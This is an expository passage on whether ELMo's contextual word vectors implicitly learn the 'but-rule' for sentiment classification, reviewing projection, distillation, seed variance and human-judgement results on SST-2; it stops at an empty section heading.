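# Whether ELMo's word representations learn syntactic and logical rules without being given them, and how to test it

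## ELMo, the but-rule, and what it means to learn a rule implicitly

ELMo, short for Embeddings from Language Models, is a neural network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released it in February 2018. They trained it only to predict a word from the words on one side of it, using plain text with no labels for clauses, negations or conjunctions. Systems that took its vectors as input still improved on many language tasks, including deciding whether a film review is favourable.

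Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, argued from part of that improvement that ELMo implicitly learns the but-rule, which earlier researchers had programmed into their classifiers by hand. The but-rule is a rule of thumb that in an English sentence of the form "A but B", where A and B are clauses, clause B determines the sentiment of the whole sentence. To judge their claim, we need to know what ELMo computes and what the rule requires. We also need to decide what "learns" means, since it could mean at least three different things here.

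### Static and contextual embeddings

Language systems begin by replacing each word with a vector, called an embedding, chosen so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. The two best-known methods of the 2010s, word2vec and GloVe, learn one vector for each word in a vocabulary from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. These embeddings are static, so "awful" has the same vector whether it comes before "but", after it, or in a sentence without "but". The network that takes these vectors as input has to learn how word order affects meaning.

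A contextual embedding represents one occurrence of a word, and the model computes it from the surrounding sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, illustrates this with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors are words like "playing", "game", "players" and "football", a mixture of nouns and verbs that leans towards sport. With ELMo, the neighbours depend on the sentence. A baseball player's "spectacular play" is close to another athlete's "excellent play", while the Broadway "play" that Olivia de Havilland signed up for is close to a sentence about actors in a successful play. An ELMo vector therefore contains information from the rest of the sentence, though this example doesn't show that the information includes the effect of "but".

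### How ELMo computes its vectors

ELMo first passes the characters of each word through 2,048 small filters that respond to short runs of letters, then through two more layers, to produce a vector of 512 numbers. This vector is still static, since it depends only on the word itself. Because ELMo computes it from spelling, it can produce one even for a word that never appeared in its training text.

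Two language models then read the sentence, one in each direction. A language model assigns probabilities to words given other words. The forward model reads from left to right and treats the probability of a sentence of $N$ words $t_1,\dots,t_N$ as a product of next-word predictions:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

The backward model predicts each word from the words that follow it. Both models are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state, using learned gates to control what the state retains and drops. Each model has two stacked LSTM layers and predicts the word from the upper layer's state.

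Peters and colleagues trained both directions together, by adjusting the weights to maximise the sum

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})+\log p(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Big)$$

The two directions share the character-based input and the final prediction layer but have separate LSTM weights. Training ran for ten passes over a corpus of about 30 million sentences. After training, the model's average perplexity was 39.7, which means predicting the next word was about as uncertain as picking among 40 equally likely words.

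ELMo's forward and backward LSTMs never exchange information inside the network. The running example will be the sentence "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful". When the forward LSTM reaches "bad", it has read only the first five words, so its state there would be the same whatever followed. Only the backward LSTM, which has already read "but the movie was awful" from right to left, can encode that "bad" is in a clause that a later clause overrides. At "awful", only the forward LSTM has read the conjunction.

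For each word the model now holds three layers of representation: the character-based vector $h_{k,0}$, and for each LSTM layer the forward and backward states joined end to end, $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$. A system that uses ELMo for some task blends the three into a single vector:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_{j=0}^{2}s_j\,h_{k,j}$$

The weights $s_0,s_1,s_2$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. The system learns all four numbers from the task's own training data and applies the same four to every word of every sentence. Four such numbers could hardly encode a but-rule, so if the blended vectors reflect the rule, the LSTM states must have reflected it already.

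In their standard method, Peters and colleagues freeze the language model's weights before training on the task, then give the task's network the ELMo vector alongside an ordinary word vector. On six benchmarks, this cut errors by 6 to 20 per cent relative to strong baselines.

BERT, which Google released later in 2018, soon overtook ELMo. It replaced the LSTMs with a transformer, an architecture that can relate every word directly to every other word, and transformers have dominated language modelling since. ELMo is now a poor choice for new products, but it has advantages over its successors for studying implicit learning. It has two LSTM layers where later models have dozens of transformer layers, and it processes text in each direction separately. Its authors also published code and trained weights, so many groups have studied the same model. In a system built for static vectors, researchers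 can swap in ELMo's embeddings, keep the rest as it was, and see what changes.

### Sentiment classification and SST-2

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. A program can usually classify a long review correctly by counting positive words like "masterpiece" and negative words like "awful". Single sentences are harder, because one "not" or "but" can reverse the opinion.

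The standard test material comes from Socher, Perelygin and colleagues' *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They took 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, used a parser to break them into 215,154 phrases, and paid three people per phrase to rate it on a slider with 25 positions. The raters saw the phrases in random order, so, as *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) points out, they rated a clause B without the clause A that came before it. That suits the but-rule well, which compares the sentiment of B on its own with the sentiment of the whole sentence.

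SST-2, the two-class version, drops the neutral sentences and merges the remaining grades into positive and negative. It has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Krishna and colleagues counted the test sentences and found that 11.5 per cent have the A-but-B form, 17.2 per cent contain a negation, and 24.5 per cent have at least one of the two, so about 4 per cent have both, as the running example does. There are only about 210 A-but-B sentences, which is a small sample for judging results on them.

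### The but-rule as a formula

Programmers had written versions of the rule before anyone looked for it in ELMo. *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis* (2016) describes a system that finds "but" in the parse of a sentence and applies a weighting of −0.25 to the clause before it. In "It is expensive, but I love it", the complaint about the price still counts, but for less.

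Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, gave the rule the logical form that later work adopted: if a sentence has the A-but-B structure, then it is positive exactly when B is positive. A classifier outputs probabilities, so they used soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. "Not $a$" has the value $1-a$, and "if $a$ then $b$" has the value $\min(1-a+b,\,1)$.

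Let $b$ be the probability that the classifier gives to "positive" when it sees clause B alone. For the label "positive", the half of the rule that runs from the sentence to the clause has the value $b$ and the half that runs back has the value 1. For the label "negative" the two values are 1 and $1-b$. What remains is to combine the halves. Hu and colleagues averaged them in their main text, which gives $(1+b)/2$ for "positive" and $(2-b)/2$ for "negative". In a footnote they offered a stricter "and", worth the sum of the halves minus one, and this yields simply $b$ and $1-b$. Krishna and colleagues adopted the stricter version. For a sentence $x$ and a label $y$,

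$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}p(y\mid B)&\text{if }x\text{ has the form A-but-B}\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a classifier gives "the movie was awful" a 95 per cent chance of being negative. Then labelling the whole running example negative satisfies the rule to degree 0.95, and labelling it positive satisfies it to degree 0.05. The averaged version would give 0.975 and 0.525, and it never falls below one half, however badly a label violates the rule.

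The formula uses the classifier's own prediction for B, which may be wrong. A classifier that mislabels B and gives the whole sentence the same label satisfies the rule but gets the sentence wrong. The formula also constrains only the outputs for $x$ and B, not how the classifier computes them.

The crudest way to follow the but-rule is to discard clause A. When Hu and colleagues fed their network only the words after "but", accuracy on the whole SST-2 test set rose from 87.2 to 87.3 per cent, a difference of about two sentences.

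### Why clause B usually wins, and when it does not

Linguists' accounts of "but" explain why the rule works and where it should fail. Lakoff (1971) distinguished two meanings of the word in *If's, and's, and but's about conjunction*. In "John is tall, but he is no good at basketball", the first clause raises an expectation and the second denies it. In "John is tall, but Bill is short", the clauses merely contrast, since the first raises no expectation about Bill's height.

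Blakemore (1989), in *Denial and Contrast*, resisted the idea that "but" has two separate meanings and traced both uses to denial. On this account, "but" signals that the hearer should draw a conclusion from the first clause and then let the second clause cancel it. The order of the clauses therefore matters. "He's a Republican, but he's honest" and "He's honest, but he's a Republican" are true in exactly the same circumstances but leave the hearer with different impressions of the man.

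The denied conclusion need not be the opposite of clause B. In *Contrast and the structure of discourse*, Toosarvandani (2014) describes an analysis by the French linguists Anscombre and Ducrot in which clause A is an argument for some third proposition, clause B is an argument against it, and the speaker presents B as the stronger of the two. In a film review, the third proposition is nearly always that the film is worth seeing. "The casting was not bad" is a mild argument for seeing it, "the movie was awful" is an argument against, and "but" shows which argument the reviewer gives more weight. This analysis provides a reason for the but-rule. It also suggests that the rule should hold better in reviews, where sentences tend to argue towards a verdict, than in English in general.

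Other uses of "but" give no such guarantee. When the word only marks a contrast, the sentence may have no overall sentiment for clause B to determine. In its corrective use, "but" replaces one description with another, as in "Liz doesn't dance, but sing." German has a separate word for this, *sondern*, while the ordinary "but" is *aber*. SST-2 contains a corrective sentence, "propelled not by characters but by caricatures", whose clause B is the fragment "by caricatures", which means little without the phrase it replaces. In "not only A but B", B adds to A instead of overriding it. Both halves of "not only dull but endless" count against the film, and the "not" doesn't soften "dull". The rule gives the right label there, but a system that had learned to discount clause A would have misread the sentence. In "everyone but Marion", the word means "except" and joins no clauses at all. Such cases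 get into the data easily because researchers generally find A-but-B sentences by searching for the word "but".

Ordinary contrastive sentences can break the rule too. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to judge each A-but-B and negation sentence in the test set. Seven of the nine called "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious" neutral, although the rule makes it negative. The paper also lists three "but" sentences on which the crowd clearly reversed the official label. In two of them, the official label had broken the rule and the crowd sided with clause B. The third calls the film *Wasabi* "slight fare indeed", then offers faint praise after "but", saying it should go down well enough with popcorn. The official label follows the rule and is positive, but five of the nine readers judged the sentence negative and four judged it neutral.

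Researchers disagree about how far the rule applies beyond film reviews. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) reports that building the rule into a classifier lowered accuracy on a set of customer reviews, and concludes that the rule does not generalise. Of the set's 3,775 entries, 413 have the A-but-B form. Hu and colleagues had reported a gain on the same set, from 84.3 to 85.3 per cent. Neither result shows how many customer-review sentences break the rule, so the disagreement may be about training methods as much as about English.

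A good model of English should therefore have learned that the but-rule has exceptions. Always applying the rule would give the wrong result for some sentences, so a model that occasionally departs from it may be more accurate.

### Three readings of the claim

"ELMo learns the but-rule" can mean that the information needed to apply the rule can be recovered from ELMo's internal states alone. That information is whether the sentence contains "but", which words follow it, and perhaps what sentiment those words carry. Researchers test this with probes, small models trained to predict such properties from the states. This is the weakest reading of the claim, because ELMo's states have to retain a good deal about earlier words just to predict later ones, and a system can hold information that it never uses.

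The claim can also be about behaviour, meaning that a classifier built on ELMo labels A-but-B sentences as the rule requires. The main 2018 result, a gain in accuracy on those sentences when ELMo vectors replace static ones, is of this kind. *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2022), the source of the running example, uses it to show how such evidence can mislead. The sentence is negative, and a classifier may give it the same negative label either because it took in "the movie was awful" or because it spotted the word "bad" in clause A and missed the "not".

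The example can be rearranged as "The casting was awful but the movie was not bad", which contains the same words. A program that counts words must give both sentences the same label, but under the rule the original is negative and the new version is weakly positive. The positive label is weak because, as Socher and colleagues note, negating a negative phrase makes it less negative but not necessarily positive. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence when the test sentences rule out the shortcuts.

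In 2013, Socher and colleagues had already used a stricter behavioural test on their own network, which builds up a sentence's sentiment along its parse tree. They too said that it had learned that the clause after "but" dominates. A sentence counted as correct only if the network correctly labelled both clauses and the point in the tree where "but" joins the second clause. On 131 sentences whose two halves differ in sentiment, the network was correct 41 per cent of the time, ahead of the other models they compared. This test can't be run on a classifier that returns only one label for the whole sentence.

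On the most demanding reading, the claim is that ELMo has a state that marks clause B as the one that counts, and that this state causally affects the classifier's output. Altering the state without changing the words should then shift the output towards clause A. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or a state, can establish this.

Evidence for one reading is not necessarily evidence for another. The states may reveal where clause B begins even if the classifier relies on the word "bad". The classifier may consistently follow the rule through its own computation, with ELMo supplying only good word vectors. Even if a state encodes the rule and affects the output, it may be outweighed by other influences, so that the final label breaks the rule.

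### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the classifier on top

If the system that Krishna and colleagues tested learned the rule, it could have done so at three points, only one of which is part of ELMo as released.

Pretraining, which consisted of word prediction on 30 million sentences, could have taught the model that "but" signals a contrast. After "the casting was not bad but the movie was", a good predictor should favor negative words. But the pretraining text had no sentiment labels, so the model could not have learned from it that the clause after "but" decides a reviewer's verdict. At most, pretraining supplies a representation of contrast that a classifier can use.

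Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned ELMo, meaning that they used the sentiment labels to train its LSTMs along with the classifier. Peters and colleagues instead froze the language model before training on the labels, after giving it at most one extra pass over the task's sentences without labels. That extra pass made almost no difference to accuracy in sentiment classification. Of the 6,920 training sentences in SST-2, 11.1 per cent have the A-but-B form, so the fine-tuned ELMo was trained on roughly 770 labelled examples of the but-rule. The labels therefore taught it the rule by example, although nobody stated the rule explicitly.

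The classifier on top, a convolutional network (CNN), learns from the same 770 examples. It slides windows of three, four and five words along the sentence, keeps the strongest response from each of its filters and bases the label on those. With static vectors, it can connect "but" to a later word only if both fit inside one window. In the running example, "but the movie was awful" is exactly five words long, so a single filter could learn to respond to that pattern without ELMo. With two more adjectives before "movie", the phrase would no longer fit. Krishna and colleagues hypothesized that ELMo should help because contextual vectors widen the stretch of sentence the CNN can in effect use. Gupta and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that the network on top is often what captures the structure.

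Comparing systems can separate these contributions. Replacing ELMo with word2vec under the same CNN shows what the CNN contributes by itself. This holds even if the word2vec vectors are fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the vector for "awful" identically in every sentence and cannot make it depend on a "but". Using frozen ELMo shows what pretraining contributes, and any further gain from unfreezing it comes from the sentiment labels.

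## Evidence from accuracy: a hand-written rule against ELMo on A-but-B sentences

The most direct evidence that a classifier has learned the but-rule is that it labels A-but-B sentences correctly, though the strength of this evidence depends on what counts as correct. The strict 2013 test required the right label for both clauses as well as for the whole sentence. The best network scored 41 per cent, two simpler networks that also followed the parse tree scored 37 and 36 per cent, and a classifier that used only words and adjacent word pairs scored 27 per cent.

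*SentiBERT* (2020) describes a similar test of BERT, in which the three items to label are X, Y and the whole phrase "X but Y". A classifier that averaged BERT's word vectors over each phrase got all three labels right for 26.1 per cent of the sentences, and a version that combined phrases along the parse tree got 30.7 per cent. Yet the averaging method scores 92.3 per cent on SST-2's development sentences. Part of the gap arises because the three-label test has a neutral class that SST-2 lacks. Even so, a system can label most sentences correctly while often mislabelling their parts, and the accuracy results for ELMo all come from whole-sentence labels.

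### Projection: correcting the output

Hu and colleagues wanted a classifier's predictions to obey the but-rule while staying close to what the network had learned from data. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the network gives to label $y$ for a whole sentence, and $r(y)$ the degree, from 0 to 1, to which that label satisfies the rule. For a single rule, their method amounts to finding the probabilities $q(y)$ that minimise

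$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+C\Big(1-\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and grows as the two move apart. The second is a penalty for breaking the rule, and $C$ sets its weight. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

$$q(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-C(1-r(y))}$$

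Hu and colleagues called this step projection and set $C$ to 6. For a sentence without "but", $r$ is 1 for both labels, so projection changes nothing.

Take the running example, "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful". Suppose a network gives the whole sentence a 0.6 chance of being positive, but gives clause B alone only 0.2. Under the strict version of the rule, $r$ is 0.2 for "positive" and 0.8 for "negative", so

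$$q(+)=\frac{0.6\,e^{-4.8}}{0.6\,e^{-4.8}+0.4\,e^{-1.2}}\approx\frac{0.0049}{0.0049+0.1205}\approx 0.04$$

The label flips from a weak positive to a near-certain negative. With the averaged version of the rule from Hu and colleagues' main text, $r$ is 0.6 and 0.9, and $q(+)$ is about 0.20, so the label still flips but the prediction is less extreme.

Log-odds make it easier to see how strong the correction is. If $b$ is the network's probability that clause B is positive, the strict version gives

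$$\log\frac{q(+)}{q(-)}=\log\frac{p(+)}{p(-)}+C(2b-1)$$

When the network gives clause B an even chance of being positive, $b$ is 0.5 and projection leaves the prediction unchanged. At $b=0.2$ the shift is −3.6, and the sentence keeps its positive label only if the network gave that label a probability above 97 per cent before projection. With $C$ at 6, then, projection comes close to copying clause B's label onto the sentence. *Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer's slides for a talk on their paper, gives the example "this movie is funny, but horribly directed", where projection lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.66 to 0.23. By the formula above, a probability of only about 66 per cent that "horribly directed" is negative is enough to produce this drop.

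Projection doesn't change the network's weights, so the network doesn't learn the rule from it. The rule is in a program that has to find the "but", run the network a second time on clause B and correct the output.

### Distillation: training the network to imitate the correction

Hu and colleagues' second technique, iterative distillation, was meant to move the rule into the weights. For each small batch of training sentences, the training program computes the network's predictions $p$, projects them to obtain $q$, and then adjusts the weights to reduce

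$$(1-\pi)\,\ell(\text{true label},\,p)+\pi\,\ell(q,\,p)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predictions match a target, and $\pi$ sets how much the network imitates $q$ instead of the true label. Early in training $q$ is poor because the network that produces it has learned very little. Hu and colleagues therefore increased $\pi$ as $1-0.95^t$ over $t$ rounds of training, from 5 per cent in the first round to about 40 per cent in the tenth. They called the network the student and its projected version the teacher, although the teacher is only the student combined with the rule.

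If distillation works, the finished network should follow the but-rule without any program searching for "but". On SST-2, the plain CNN scored 87.2 per cent, the distilled student 88.8, and the student with a final projection 89.3. Applying the projection to the plain CNN gave 87.9. Hu and colleagues concluded that distillation had transferred the rule into the network's weights. They also trained a network through the projection from the start, which scored 88.3 per cent with the projection and 85.1 without it.

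### What 100 runs changed

None of these SST-2 figures account for variation between random seeds. Krishna and colleagues trained the plain CNN on sentence labels 100 times, changing only the seed, and its test accuracy ranged from 83.47 to 87.20 per cent, a difference of 3.73 points or about 68 sentences. The improvement that Hu and colleagues reported was 2.1 points, which is smaller than this range.

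Krishna and colleagues then reran Hu and colleagues' published code with 100 seeds. They kept the original settings and trained on labelled phrases as well as sentences.

| Method (phrase-level training) | SST-2, as Hu and colleagues reported | SST-2, average of 100 runs | A-but-B sentences, average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distillation | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
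| Projection | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Both | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Averaging reverses the ranking of the two techniques. Projection raises accuracy on A-but-B sentences by 9.3 points, while distillation raises it by 1.9, or about four sentences out of 210. Adding distillation to projection makes the result slightly worse. The figures for projection are also consistent with each other. Projection can only change sentences that contain "but", and its gains of 9.3 points on the 210 sentences and 1.07 points on the full 1,821 both amount to between 19 and 20 sentences.

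Gupta and colleagues later found almost no gain in accuracy from distillation either. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* offers only weak evidence of a gain. Its distilled network scores 82.9 per cent on SST-2's A-but-B sentences, against 79.0 for the plain CNN and 88.7 for a network that sees only clause B. But the paper gives a single figure per network for SST-2, with no spread. Discarding clause A raised overall accuracy by a full point in that paper and by a tenth of a point when Hu and colleagues tried it, and the variation between seeds is easily large enough to explain the difference.

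Krishna and colleagues conclude in their slides that "Distilled neural nets aren't learning logic rules". The cause may be the CNN's design rather than the distillation. With static vectors and five-word windows, the CNN has no good way to represent that a word comes after a "but" nine words back, however often the training signal rewards it for doing so. Contextual embeddings would supply that information, which is why the comparison with ELMo is interesting.

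### ELMo without the rule

Krishna and colleagues trained every system in the ELMo experiments on sentence labels only, again with 100 seeds each. All the systems used the same CNN, and the ELMo versions were fine-tuned.

| Method (sentence-level training) | SST-2 | A-but-B | A-but-B or negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 85.98 | 78.69 | 80.13 |
| Distillation | 86.11 | 79.04 | not given |
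| Projection | 86.54 | 83.40 | not given |
| Distillation and projection | 86.62 | 83.32 | not given |
| ELMo | 88.89 | 86.51 | 87.24 |
| ELMo and projection | 88.96 | 87.20 | not given |

ELMo raises accuracy on A-but-B sentences by 7.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the hand-written rule. Adding the rule to ELMo by projection brings another 0.7 points, which is one or two more sentences classified correctly. Krishna and colleagues compared the distributions of accuracy over random seeds with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and required a significance level of 0.001. The gains from ELMo and from adding projection to the plain CNN met this threshold, but the gains from distillation and from adding projection to ELMo did not.

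The ELMo classifier, without the rule, did better than the classifier that had it, and adding the rule to the ELMo classifier hardly helped. This is the main argument that ELMo learned the rule implicitly.

With phrase-level training, however, the plain CNN with projection, the hand-written rule, reached 89.56 per cent on A-but-B sentences. That was the best score with such training in Krishna and colleagues' paper, and three points above ELMo's. Phrase-level training adds 76,961 labelled phrases, many of them clauses or parts of clauses, and probably makes the network better at judging clause B by itself, which projection depends on entirely. Krishna and colleagues didn't train ELMo on phrases, so their result shows that ELMo beats the rule when labels are scarce.

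### Where the extra correct sentences fall

The overall gain of 2.9 points is about 53 test sentences. Krishna and colleagues calculated that about 32 of these have "but" or a negation, although such sentences make up only a quarter of the test set. The plain CNN gets 255 sentences wrong on average, 89 of them in that quarter. Their percentages allow a finer breakdown, with numbers rounded to whole sentences:

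| Test sentences | Number | CNN errors | ELMo errors | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-but-B | 210 | 45 | 28 | 37% |
| Negation without "but" | 237 | 44 | 29 | 35% |
| Neither | 1,374 | 166 | 145 | 13% |
| All | 1,821 | 255 | 202 | 21% |

ELMo removes 36 per cent of the plain CNN's errors on sentences with "but" or a negation, and 13 per cent of its errors on the rest. If ELMo simply provided better word vectors all round, we would expect a fairly even fall. On these sentences, about a quarter of the total, the error rate falls from 20 to 13 per cent. On the rest it falls from 12 to 11 per cent, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from about 8 percentage points to about 2.

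But the negation row is a problem for the claim about the but-rule in particular, because ELMo helps as much with "not" as with "but". It may have learned a separate rule for each construction. A simpler explanation is that its vectors give the CNN information about each word's context, which helps wherever a word's effect depends on that context. Such a system would do well on A-but-B sentences without containing anything that corresponds to the but-rule.

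### Distance from the rule

Krishna and colleagues' second argument uses the KL divergence between each classifier's predictions and their projected versions, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. A small value means that projection barely has to move the predictions. Averaged over A-but-B sentences and seeds, the value was 0.27 for the plain CNN, 0.26 for the distilled CNN and 0.13 for ELMo. They read this as confirmation that ELMo's predictions already lie close to the rule, which would explain why projection adds so little. (Their third argument is a set of similarity maps of the words within a sentence.)

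To give a sense of scale, the divergence in the worked example, where projection moved 0.6 to 0.04, is 0.73 in natural logarithms.

The target $q$ depends on the classifier's own prediction for clause B, not the clause's true sentiment, so the divergence measures whether that prediction is consistent with the one for the whole sentence. If clause B is "the movie was awful" and the classifier labels both the clause and the whole sentence positive, the divergence is low even though both labels are wrong. This is arguably the right way to test whether ELMo follows the rule, since a system can apply a rule faithfully to a wrong premise.

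The divergence's dependence on confidence is more troublesome. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.2 for both clause B and the whole sentence, the two predictions agree exactly, yet projection still lowers 0.2 to 0.007, and the divergence is 0.19. If a more confident classifier gives 0.02 for both, the agreement is no better, but the divergence is only 0.02. ELMo could therefore have halved the divergence just by making more confident predictions. Counting how often a classifier gives clause B and the whole sentence the same label would avoid this problem, but Krishna and colleagues don't report such a count.

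### Sentences that people disagree about

Some errors on A-but-B sentences occur because the sentence's sentiment is ambiguous. In an example from Krishna and colleagues' slides, "Beautiful film, but those who have read the book will be disappointed", a reader could defend labelling the sentence positive or negative. If ELMo's gain came mostly from sentences like this, it would be little evidence that ELMo had learned rules.

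To check, Krishna and colleagues used their nine readers' judgements of the 447 test sentences with "but" or a negation, scoring negative as 0, neutral as 0.5 and positive as 1. The judges were paid crowd workers and seven unpaid helpers, including two of the authors. The researchers averaged the nine scores for each sentence and chose a threshold $x$ of at least 0.5. A sentence counted as positive if its average was above $x$, negative if it was below $1-x$, and neutral otherwise. They then removed the neutral sentences, so raising the threshold leaves only the sentences that people found clear. For example, "Flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" averaged 0.56, so it counts as positive at a threshold of 0.5 but is removed at 0.6.

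| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences removed | 10 | 70 | 95 | 234 |
| Sentences with the opposite of their official label | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Agreement between judges (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Plain CNN, accuracy | 81.32 | 83.54 | 84.54 | 87.55 |
| ELMo, accuracy | 87.56 | 90.00 | 91.31 | 93.14 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when judges agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. By the usual convention, 0.38 is "fair" agreement and 0.58 is "moderate". The highest threshold excludes more than half of the sentences, so much of this benchmark consists of sentences whose sentiment is debatable.

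ELMo's lead over the plain CNN does not depend on the ambiguous sentences. It stays between 5.6 and 6.8 percentage points at every threshold. Both models make fewer errors on the clearer sentences, so the relative reduction in errors grows from 33 to 45 per cent. At a threshold of 0.90, which leaves 213 sentences, the plain CNN gets about 27 wrong and ELMo about 15.

Projection shows the opposite pattern. Its benefit on A-but-B sentences shrinks as the threshold rises, and beyond 0.85 it lowers average accuracy. ELMo remains the best system on those sentences at every threshold. This makes it less likely that ELMo has learned the rule Hu and colleagues wrote down, because an advantage that came from applying that rule should also fade on clear sentences. ELMo may have learned a better version of the rule that includes its exceptions, or it may classify clause B more accurately.

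### Pretraining or sentiment labels?

Because Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned ELMo, the 86.51 per cent reflects both pretraining and the sentiment labels. In *PERCY*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) separated these effects by testing frozen and fine-tuned vectors, each with a CNN and an LSTM classifier. They tested all 1,078 A-but-B sentences in SST-2 by cross-validation, which puts each sentence in the test set in turn. They also reported accuracy on tweets that join two clauses with "but", "yet", "though" or "while", which made up about half of a set of 50,000.

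| Classifier and data | word2vec, frozen | ELMo, frozen | word2vec, fine-tuned | ELMo, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, SST-2 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 97.5 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 90.0 |
| CNN, tweets | 67.0 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| LSTM, tweets | 70.6 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 74.6 |

With the CNN, frozen ELMo beats frozen word2vec by 6.6 points on SST-2 and 8.6 points on tweets. Pretraining alone seems to account for a gain about as large as the one Krishna and colleagues found with fine-tuning. This is the best evidence from accuracy that ELMo contained the useful information before any training on sentiment labels.

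The 97.5 per cent for fine-tuned ELMo is hard to believe. Even at the most lenient threshold, Krishna and colleagues' crowd matched the official label on only 422 of 447 sentences, or 94 per cent, so the classifier would agree with the official labels better than nine human readers do. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports an average of 95.7 per cent for a much later model on SST-2 sentences of every kind, most of which are easier. Fine-tuning ELMo under the CNN also adds almost 16 points on SST-2 but less than one on tweets. One possible cause is leakage between rounds of cross-validation, which would mean the model had already seen some of its test sentences. Until someone repeats the experiment, the results for frozen ELMo are the ones to rely on.

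An LSTM classifier can carry information from "but" to a later word without help from the embeddings. ELMo raises its accuracy by only two or three points on tweets, and frozen ELMo doesn't raise it at all on SST-2. (Some of the SST-2 runs with the LSTM may have trained badly, since adding distillation to frozen ELMo lowered the score to 65 per cent.) ELMo therefore helps most when the classifier can't capture context on its own. This fits Krishna and colleagues' hypothesis that contextual vectors give the CNN access to a wider context. We would also expect this result if ELMo supplied context in general and the classifier learned how to use "but".

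### Data, size and context

ELMo was trained on different text from word2vec, has far more weights, builds its word representations from spelling, and adjusts them to the rest of the sentence. Only the last difference could encode the but-rule, and comparing ELMo with word2vec can't isolate its effect.

The 13 per cent fall in errors on sentences with neither "but" nor negation gives a rough idea of how much ELMo helps in general. It would be wrong to credit the rule with the difference between this and the 37 per cent fall on A-but-B sentences, because A-but-B sentences contain at least two clauses, and better word vectors may help more in longer and more complicated sentences.

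ELMo's static lowest layer offers a cleaner control. A classifier given only this layer would keep ELMo's training text and character input but lose all context, so the gap between it and the full model would come from the LSTM layers. Krishna and colleagues did not include this comparison. It would rule out the most obvious rival explanations, though it would not show what kind of context helps.

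### How certain the gain is

The 100 seeds address only the chance variation between training runs. Scores also vary with the particular items in a benchmark. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training methods for a language model, separates the two sources. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the error from the choice of items was ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was about twice as large.

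For the plain CNN on SST-2, the variation between runs and the sampling error from the test set are probably about equal. The spread of the 100 runs suggests a standard deviation of around 0.75 points, and the size of the test set implies a sampling error of about 0.8 points. Averaging over 100 runs almost eliminates the variation between runs but doesn't reduce the sampling error, because every run was tested on the same 1,821 sentences. For the 210 A-but-B sentences, the sampling error is close to 3 points. Krishna and colleagues' significance test shows that ELMo reliably beats the CNN on these 210 sentences, but it doesn't show how ELMo would do on another 210.

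Whether ELMo's lead of 16 or 17 sentences could be due to chance depends on how often each classifier is right where the other is wrong. If ELMo makes no mistakes that the CNN avoids, every difference between them favours ELMo, and chance would almost never produce such a result. If the two never make the same mistake, ELMo corrects the CNN's 45 errors and introduces 28 new ones, and a lead this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The actual overlap in their errors is somewhere between these extremes, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain by several points in either direction.

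Average accuracy also doesn't show which sentences change. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, runs that differed only in their seed had nearly identical accuracies on a yes/no reading test but gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions. ELMo gets 16 more sentences right on average, but these may not be the same 16 in each run, as they should be if the model had firmly learned a rule.

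The larger problem is the benchmark's size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and concluded that SST-2 had become too small to measure further progress among the best models. A-but-B sentences make up only about a ninth of its test set. The tweet test set provides a larger sample, with roughly 5,000 tweets that have a contrastive structure, and frozen ELMo's lead as input to the CNN is just as large on them. Without a score for the remaining tweets, however, it is unclear whether ELMo helps specifically with contrast or with tweets in general.

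### Sentences that need no rule

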